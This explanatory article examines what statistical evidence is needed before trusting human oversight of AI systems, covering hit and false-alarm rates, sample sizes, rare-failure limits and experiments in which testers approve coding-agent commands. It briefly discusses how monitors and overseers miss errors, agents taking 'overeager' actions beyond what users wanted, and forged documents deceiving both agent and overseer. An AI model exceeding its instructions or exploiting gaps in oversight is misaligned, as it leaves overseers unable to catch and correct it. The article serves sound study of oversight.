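# What evidence should be required before trusting a human oversight mechanism

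## What human oversight is and what it means to say that it works

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, monitors, reviews, approves, overrides or stops what the system does, in order to prevent harm. For example, a radiologist may check an AI-written report, or a programmer may approve the commands of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and AI developers often cite oversight when they argue that a product is safe.

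*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns and trains people to monitor a system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. The aim is to "sufficiently" mitigate the risks of using the system for a specific task. The measure of effectiveness is "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". By that measure, oversight by an attentive, well-trained person with a stop button is effective only if it reduces harm.

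*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human takes part. It warns that they can feel this way even when the human improves nothing.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

AI coding agents commonly use action-by-action approval, in which the agent pauses before it runs a command and continues once the user clicks to allow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this leads to approval fatigue, where after enough prompts users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

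In monitoring, the system acts without waiting for the person, but the person can step in. When Uber tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a safety driver sat in each car to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the approver a gate and the monitor a switch. The process stops if the approver leaves but continues unsupervised if the monitor does. They would reserve the word "oversight" for the monitor's role, arguing that a person who must click "approve" on every decision is part of the process and may click without judging anything. Common usage includes both roles, and an approver who does judge can also prevent harm, so both need evidence that they work.

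In the setting of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors review records of conversations between students and an AI system afterwards and give structured feedback on its answers. The students have already read those answers, so the feedback can improve only later ones. Baum and Laux point out that if an office holds all its automated decisions until a weekly check, the checker can still prevent harm from each of them, so elapsed time is not what matters here.

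Many organisations will need more than one form of oversight. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects the report on a single patient, a system designer watches for a slow decline across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adds a form in which a person sets the limits and escalation rules before an agent starts, because checking every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

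### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to object

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake, so measuring their performance takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that the overseer detects. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer rejects. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but is useless, because they also reject every acceptable output.

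*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a way to understand how people find errors in AI output. In this theory, every output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average than sound ones, and sensitivity is how far apart the two groups look to the overseer. Because the groups overlap, the overseer has to choose a level of suspicion at which to object, which is called the response bias or criterion.

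Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. Take an overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Sensitivity comes to about 1.90 and the criterion to about 0.70, and the positive sign means that this person wants fairly strong evidence before objecting. Now suppose a manager tells the overseer to be stricter, and nothing else changes. On the same sensitivity, a hit rate of 80% brings a false-alarm rate of about 15%, and a hit rate of 90% brings one of about 27%. The overseer has become no better at telling good from bad. A company that reports only the improved hit rate has left out the half of the result that would reveal this.

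Accuracy scores can also hide such a shift. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether word puzzles contained a theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. In all three designs where the AI made a recommendation, people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The experiment shows how a threshold can move unnoticed, but it provides little evidence about how well professionals oversee AI, because the participants were lay people doing puzzles and a "hit" meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error.

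Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong. In signal detection terms, a reader who trusts the machine may look less carefully, which lowers sensitivity, or may see the discrepancy and defer anyway, which raises the amount of evidence needed to object. Better displays might help a reader who looks less carefully, but one who defers may need permission to disagree.

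All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs were wrong. A missed tumour can usually be identified eventually, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that a tester looking for unfair treatment first has to choose a standard of fairness, and the hit rate will depend on that choice.

### From a visible error to a successful stop

To say that a human keeps a system safe is to claim that an error will be visible in what the overseer sees, that the overseer will notice it and act in time, and that the action will succeed without causing new harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) laid much of the groundwork for this approach, with conditions that cover the overseer's access to information, power to intervene and intentions.

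What a person can see depends on when in the process they review the agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Showing everything does not solve this problem. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants shown a long display of an agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects.

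Even experts can fail to notice that a system is malfunctioning. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI system whose reliability fell in stages from 90% to zero. Afterwards, only six reported having noticed the decline, rising to 18 when the experimenters asked directly about changes in the system. The failure in Tempe was more basic, because the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

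Human overseers sometimes have no time to correct an error. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which is over before a driver could correct it. In other cases, overseers have time but little real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support, and advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

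The last link can fail because a stop comes too late to undo a payment, or because it leaves a job half-finished and in a worse state than if it had been completed. The AI Act accordingly refers to bringing a system to a halt "in a safe state". An overseer also does damage by overriding a correct output, and a count of caught errors does not include that damage.

### Ten thousand actions

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are harmful. That 1% is the prevalence, the share of outputs the overseer sees that are harmful or wrong. As above, the overseer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. We also assume that 90% of attempts to stop a harmful action succeed.

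Of the 100 harmful actions, the overseer notices 60 and stops 54, so 46 take effect. Of the 9,900 harmless actions, the overseer blocks 495, counting every false alarm as a block. The overseer catches most of the harmful actions, but about eight of every nine objections are wrong. The table keeps the overseer the same and changes only the prevalence of harmful actions.

| Prevalence | Harmful actions | Stopped | Take effect | Harmless actions blocked | Share of objections that are right |
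|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 | about 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 54 | 46 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 450 | 57% |

The overseer stops 54% of the harm in every row, but the amount that gets through varies by a factor of a hundred. In the top row, 99 of 100 objections are mistaken, and a person in that position would probably become less willing to object. Schlicker and colleagues remark that vigilance is especially hard to maintain when a system has previously performed flawlessly. The fixed hit rate therefore simplifies the arithmetic but probably overstates how well the overseer performs when errors are rare.

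Prevalence also depends on which actions reach the overseer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how far AI companies hand research and its review over to AI, puts the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. Automatic monitors do most of the reviewing and pass on what they flag. Suppose the overseer in the example sits behind a less selective filter, which flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. The overseer now sees 278 actions, of which 80, or 29%, are harmful. If the overseer's own rates don't change, they notice 48 of the harmful actions and stop about 43. They wrongly block only about 10 harmless ones, far fewer than without the filter. But 57 harmful actions now take effect instead of 46. A test of the overseer alone would miss this increase, because their hit rate is still 60% and doesn't count the 20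 harmful actions the filter missed.

### Possible, better than nothing, or safe enough

People who say that oversight works may mean that it is possible, that it is better than no oversight, or that the remaining risk is below a stated limit. The three claims need different evidence.

Showing that oversight is possible requires only evidence that the overseer has the information, the authority and a working control, and perhaps one successful intervention. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists of this kind (is there a stop button, has the overseer had training) with studies that test whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A checklist takes little effort and can expose an arrangement that could never work, but it doesn't measure how often overseers catch bad outputs.

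The claim that oversight beats no oversight needs a comparator, the alternative against which the overseen system is measured. This can be the AI alone, the person alone or an automatic check. In the example at 1% prevalence, the agent alone would have taken 100 harmful actions, with no wrongful blocks. The overseer prevents 54 of those harms but wrongly blocks 495 actions, so oversight is better than the agent alone only if one harm is worse than about nine wrongful blocks. That is surely true if the harm is a deleted database, but it may not be if the harm is a clumsy e-mail.

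When the AI is more accurate than the person reviewing it, review can easily make results worse. In-Mind describes a hypothetical medical system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If those doctors have the 60% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and each justified objection repairs a plan while each mistaken one spoils a plan, then out of 100 plans they repair 6 and spoil 4.5, leaving 91.5 right. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, they spoil 9 and the total falls to 87, below the 90 that the AI gets right alone.

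The same people can succeed or fail as overseers depending on what their performance is compared with. In the heart-sound experiment, when the AI was 90% reliable, participants with its support were right 81% of the time, so their involvement made the results worse than the AI's alone. When the AI was always wrong, they were right 58% of the time, far more often than the AI but less often than participants were before seeing its advice. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify in advance whether success means exceeding the AI or not falling below the unaided human. Gaube and colleagues also describe the more demanding goal of having the human and the AI together outperform either alone.

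A limit on the remaining risk is harder to establish, because it concerns absolute numbers in a particular setting. Suppose the limit is 10 harmful actions in 10,000. The overseer in the example stays within it at a prevalence of 0.1% but far exceeds it at 1%, with the same skill. Even an overseer who noticed every harmful action would only just meet the limit at 1% prevalence, because one attempted stop in ten fails. The evidence therefore has to cover prevalence and the success of interventions as well as the overseer's hit rate. It also has to cover severity, because if the errors that are hardest to see are also the most damaging, stopping 54% of harmful actions could prevent much less than 54% of the harm. A test made up mainly of easy, minor errors would not reveal this.

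## How many people and how many errors a test needs

A measured hit rate depends partly on luck. The overseer in the earlier example truly detects 60% of errors, but in a test with 50 errors this person could easily catch 26 or 34. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. For a hit rate H measured on n errors, a common approximation to the 95% interval is

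H ± 1.96 × √(H(1 − H) / n)

If an overseer catches 30 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 46% to 74%. With 300 of 500, it narrows to between 56% and 64%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of errors, so halving it takes four times as many. Testers rarely know of enough real errors, so they often plant known errors in the work.

The false-alarm rate needs its own sample of acceptable outputs. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two percentage points takes about 456 outputs. The rate could then still be anywhere from 3% to 7%, which would mean about 300 to 690 wrongful blocks over the 9,900 harmless actions in the earlier example.

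### A perfect score

The approximation breaks down when an overseer catches every planted error, because the interval then has no width, even after a test with only two errors. Instead, a tester can ask how often a worse overseer would get the same perfect score. Someone with a hit rate of R catches n errors in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a hit rate above R with confidence C, the tester needs an n large enough that an overseer at exactly R would get a perfect score with probability at most 1 − C. This gives

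n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses this formula for self-driving cars. Showing with 95% confidence that an overseer's hit rate is above 95% requires an n of 58.4, so the overseer has to catch all of 59 planted errors.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. By this rule, supporting a claim that the overseer misses fewer than 1% of errors takes about 300 catches in a row, and supporting a claim of fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

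To support the claim that an overseer catches at least 95% of errors, a test needs 59 errors if the overseer misses none, 93 if they miss one, and 124 if they miss two. Testers should choose the number of errors in advance, because repeating the test until the overseer gets a perfect score invalidates the calculation. An overseer who catches exactly 95% of errors has about a 5% chance of passing one 59-error test, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Good overseers can also fail, since one who catches 99% of errors has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59.

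The limit of 5% missed errors is a cautious bound, and the best estimate is lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations to be conservative. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of them makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose an overseer notices all 59 errors in one test, and all 59 attempted stops succeed in a separate test. Multiplying the two 95% lower bounds on success gives only about 90% for noticing and stopping together. If the two steps fail independently, the same results support 95%.

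### Repeated trials on the same people

The calculations so far treat each planted error as an independent trial. In practice, a tester usually gives many errors to a few people, and some people are better at catching errors than others. Suppose half of a company's overseers catch every error and half catch 90%, for an average of 95%. If 59 randomly chosen overseers each receive one error, the chance of a perfect score is about 5%, matching the formula. If one randomly chosen overseer receives all 59, the chance is about 50%, because half the time the tester has picked someone who never misses an error.

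The design effect measures how much information this kind of repetition costs. If each person receives m errors, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between people. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 20 overseers, 50 errors each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and the 1,000 trials are worth about 169. For a hit rate of 60%, the margin of error grows from 3 percentage points to more than 7.

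At an average hit rate of 60%, a correlation of 0.1 means that individual hit rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so many overseers would be below 45% or above 75%. The table keeps ρ at 0.1 and varies the numbers of people and errors.

| Overseers | Errors each | Total trials | Design effect | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 169 |
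| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.9 | 526 |

Giving the same 20 people ten times as many errors adds only 27 effective trials. At this correlation, 20 people can never provide more than 200 effective trials, however long the test lasts. Recruiting 100 people gives far more information for the same total effort.

Errors cluster too. Fifty planted errors may be ten variations on each of five types, such as wrong dates or deleted files, and an overseer who doesn't know to look for one type may miss all ten. If the type of error accounts for another tenth of the variation, and all 20 overseers see the same 50 errors, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as about 39 independent ones. If all 50 errors were of different types, that number would rise to about 128. The tester therefore has to sample error types as well as people, because adding overseers can't make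 up for testing too few types.

Differences in difficulty also weaken the case for adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% of errors will get past both. But suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and half the errors are hard. Each still misses 40% overall, but 25% of errors now get past both. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this argument about separately written computer programs. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment that supports this. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the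 versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

A list of planted errors can only include types that somebody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to limit the risk from other types. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator, a method from the 1950s for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The basic estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 200 randomly sampled agent sessions contain 12 types of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session brings a new type is roughly 6%. The paper derives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. The bound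 assumes that the sessions are sampled at random from the work the system will do, or from a different mix of tasks that the tester can correct for. The tester also needs a reliable way to recognise a failure and to tell whether its type is new.

### Small experiments and inflated effects

Many experiments compare two groups, such as overseers who took a training course and overseers who didn't. Researchers usually call a difference between the groups statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the course has no effect. Statistical power is the probability that the study finds a significant difference if the course does have an effect.

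Suppose the course raises the average hit rate from 60% to 65%. In a test with 50 errors per person, observed hit rates would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, partly from real differences between people and partly from luck. The standardised effect is therefore 5/17, or about 0.3. With 20 people per group, the standard error of the standardised difference is √(2/20), or 0.32. This gives a power of about 16%, so the company would fail to detect the course's effect about five times out of six.

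A significant result from this test would be misleading. To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is 0.62, or about 10 points. The true effect is half that size, so an accurate estimate cannot be significant. If journals or companies report only significant results, readers will see only estimates that are at least double the truth. This effect inflation can happen even when the people who ran the study are honest. Reporting every result removes this source of bias.

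*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a significant result can mislead. A Type M (magnitude) error is an estimate of the wrong size. The paper measures it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. In the training example, the exaggeration ratio is about 2.6, so the average significant study would report a gain of about 13 points. About 1% of significant results would suggest that the course does harm. If the true standardised effect were 0.2, significant results would exaggerate it almost fourfold on average, and about 5% of them would have the wrong sign.

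Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors when it falls below about 10%. At 80% power, a common target in medical research, the average exaggeration is only 12%. Reaching 80% power for a standardised effect of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group.

Even a large sample can have low power if the true effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter. Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this study would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

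These calculations need an outside estimate of the true effect, because a small study's own estimate may already be inflated. Baguley (2004), in *Understanding statistical power in the context of applied research*, also warns against the standard labels "small", "medium" and "large", which don't show whether an effect matters in practice. *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight experiment in which people monitored a drone, assumed a medium effect and calculated that it needed 271 participants for 95% power. It ended up with 274, which is enough if the assumption is right but could be far too few if the real effect is half as large. In a neighbouring field, Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, found many underpowered tests, and signs that those with less power reported inflated effects.

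Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the idea of Type S errors conceptually incoherent and would rather teach critical effect sizes, the smallest observed effects that can reach significance. Gelman replied that he still recommends calculating Type S and Type M errors, though the calculations rest on strong assumptions. The disagreement makes little difference to someone reading an oversight study, because both approaches show that a study with 20 people per group can find a modest effect significant only by overestimating it. In the training example, the critical effect size is 0.62 whatever the true effect is, while the exaggeration ratio of 2.6 depends on the guess that the true effect is 0.3.

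A test can also gain power without more people. Baguley mentions more accurate measurement, a stronger version of the intervention and a better design. If the company were testing a new screen layout instead of a course, each person could work with both layouts, which would mostly cancel out differences between people. With 20 people, 50 errors per layout and a gain of 5 points for everyone, power would rise to roughly two in three. This design suits a course less well, because people can't undo their training.

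### Showing that a change does no harm

Companies often want to show that a cheaper arrangement is just as good. Suppose a company halves the time allowed for each review, compares 20 overseers under each time limit, and finds hit rates of 60% and 58%. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 8, so the data are compatible with a serious decline as well as with no change. If the shorter time really lowered the hit rate by 5 points, a study of this size would fail to detect the loss about 84% of the time. Any small study is likely to find no significant difference, so a company that treats that result as proof of safety has an incentive to run small studies.

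A non-inferiority test requires the company to show that a change does not cause an unacceptable loss. Before collecting data, the company sets a margin, which is the largest loss it would accept. It can call the new arrangement non-inferior only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. With a margin of 5 points, the study above fails because its interval extends to a loss of 12 points. With 175 people per group, the interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so an observed loss of 1 point would pass but a loss of 2 points would not. Showing equivalence also requires the interval to exclude a gain larger than the margin.

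Baguley notes that the researcher has to say what size of effect matters in practice, so statistics cannot supply the margin. In the example with 100 harmful actions among 10,000, a loss of 5 points in the hit rate means the overseer misses 5 more harmful actions, and the company has to decide whether it could accept that. The false-alarm rate needs its own margin, because otherwise an arrangement could pass by making overseers object to almost everything.

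A careless study helps the company pass a non-inferiority test because it makes the groups look alike. For example, if the planted errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, a harmful change will appear to do no damage. Small permitted losses can also add up. Four changes in a row, each within 5 points of the arrangement before it, could lower the hit rate from 60% to 40% without failing a test. Comparing every change with the original arrangement prevents this.

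### Failures too rare to test for

The rule of three also shows why direct testing cannot rule out rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a million ends in catastrophe, a company needs about three million actions without one. At ten seconds per action, reviewing them would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take more than 4,000 years.

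Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed.

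Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief on the evidence. An observer with no useful prior belief who has seen 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds of another 1,000. In their analysis, an observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the system will probably run for a million without failure only if they essentially believed it already. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. An observer who starts from ignorance and sees ten projects out of ten succeed should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success.

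One way around the problem is to measure separately how often the agent attempts something catastrophic and how often the overseer misses it. If 30,000 actions pass without a catastrophic attempt, the rate of such attempts is probably no higher than about one in 10,000. If the overseer also catches 59 planted errors out of 59, its miss rate is probably no higher than about 5%. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one catastrophe in 200,000 actions, which would have taken 600,000 actions to support by direct testing. This assumes that the overseer is as good at catching real catastrophic actions as planted ones. If a forged document deceives the agent into attempting something catastrophic, the same document may deceive the overseer. In the worst case, the overseer misses every catastrophic attempt, and the true catastrophe rate could be one in 10,000.

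Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can make a system look far safer than it is. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing per run. If the programs fail independently and run once a second, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as about one in 100. Even a century of testing might not show whether the programs fail independently, because joint failures can be too rare to observe in that time but still frequent enough to make the estimate badly wrong.

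*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same perfect record can support very different claims. In its example, a dangerous task has four steps, and an AI agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% over at least 169 attempts in real use. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same claim for only ten attempts. The second case is like having an overseer who blocks one step and lets the agent try again from there. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test does not check this.

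Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a tester can sample many answers and estimate the probability of a harmful one, even when most are harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did this for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The researchers fitted a line, on a transformed scale, to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to predict how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set would be. Across all their settings, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the pattern among the riskiest queries continues beyond the test.

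*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate for the increase. Both methods estimate how often the model fails, and neither is easy to apply to the person checking the model. A tester can't show an overseer the same case a thousand times, because the overseer will remember it. The tester also can't use the correction for extra failures to work out how vigilant the overseer would be if failures were as rare as they are in real work.

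Safety engineers have long recognised this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing. An estimate for rarer failures therefore has to rest partly on assumptions, which the developer can at least state openly. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for qualifying AI agents for business use, treats the human reviewer's success rate as either something to measure or an explicit assumption. Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, neither of them appealing. Developers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can reach, or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment.

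## Controlled experiments in which people check AI decisions and agents

One-in-a-billion failures are too rare to wait for, so researchers can instead plant an ordinary error and see whether someone catches it. In recent experiments with AI agents, people caught errors about 14% to 60% of the time, depending on the task and on what the researchers counted as an error.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

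Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve its commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions as safe or risky) blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that the company used to justify the change.

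A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt was altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt was false, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.6%. The interval needs no correction for repeated trials because each person faced only one dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so both blocked the same 137 commands.

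| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgment to the classifier's would have raised the number of catches from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some errors seem to be hard for both to catch, as with two human reviewers.

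The testers and the classifier worked separately, so the table can't show how well they would perform together. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might examine each more closely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on), but the experiment did not test that kind of review.

The testers' 13.6% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish their false-alarm rate. Suppose they rejected 3% of routine commands, the rate at which the company says its users reject real prompts. Their sensitivity d′ would be about 0.8, well below the 1.90 of the overseer in the earlier example. If they instead rejected 13.6% of routine commands, d′ would be zero, meaning they did no better than rejecting prompts at random.

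The classifier's 89% score also depends on the test. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a competing approval system, Anthropic has reported that the classifier misses 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent does more than the user wanted. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. All of these miss rates are far below the testers' 86%. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If there were only ten, the classifier's score would be based on closer to ten independent trials than 1,053.

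Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions got longer. But each tester saw one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people instead of tracking the same person over time. If the software had placed the command at random, growing fatigue or habit would be a good explanation. Anthropic says only that the command came partway through. If it came after a fixed amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who might have approved it at any point. Even random placement would leave a milder version of this problem, because only people with long sessions could see the command late. The size of the late group is also unknown, and if it had 60 people, 5% would be three of them.

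Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Before the company published its evaluations, Cat Wu of Anthropic said the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to the programmer Simon Willison. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is much too large to be due to chance, but Anthropic decided what to publish, and the choice of commands and coding tasks could have made people appear to perform worse than they do at work.

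Testers also had no code of their own to lose, but developers' reports about their real work suggest that this is only part of the explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. This supports the idea that careful people approve commands without checking them closely, but a survey of volunteers can't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

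### Silent and visible defects

People may be bad at approving commands because each approval takes only a second. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave people more time and better tools. In the main experiment, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

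Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers report that participants readily identified the visible defects, but this was partly because the experiment pointed out the problem in a comment and did not let anyone continue until the checks passed.

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not.

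Most participants who missed a defect had still tried to check the code. One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

The researchers followed all 71 attempts step by step to see where checking failed. In 65, the participant did more than run the required checks. In 40, they tested a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases. In the other five, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand what it meant. Of the 30 recognised defects, 26 were fixed, and two more were fixed by other routes.

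This makes activity logs poor evidence of oversight. A company could show that its reviewers nearly always ran extra checks, even though most of them let the defect through. Typing speed and cursor movements did not distinguish success from failure, and gaze and heart rate were not reliable markers either. Participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair.

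The 39% average is specific to the six defects tested. Participants fixed only 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task but 75% in the easiest, so a different selection could have produced a very different average. Success also varied with skill, as self-rated beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success.

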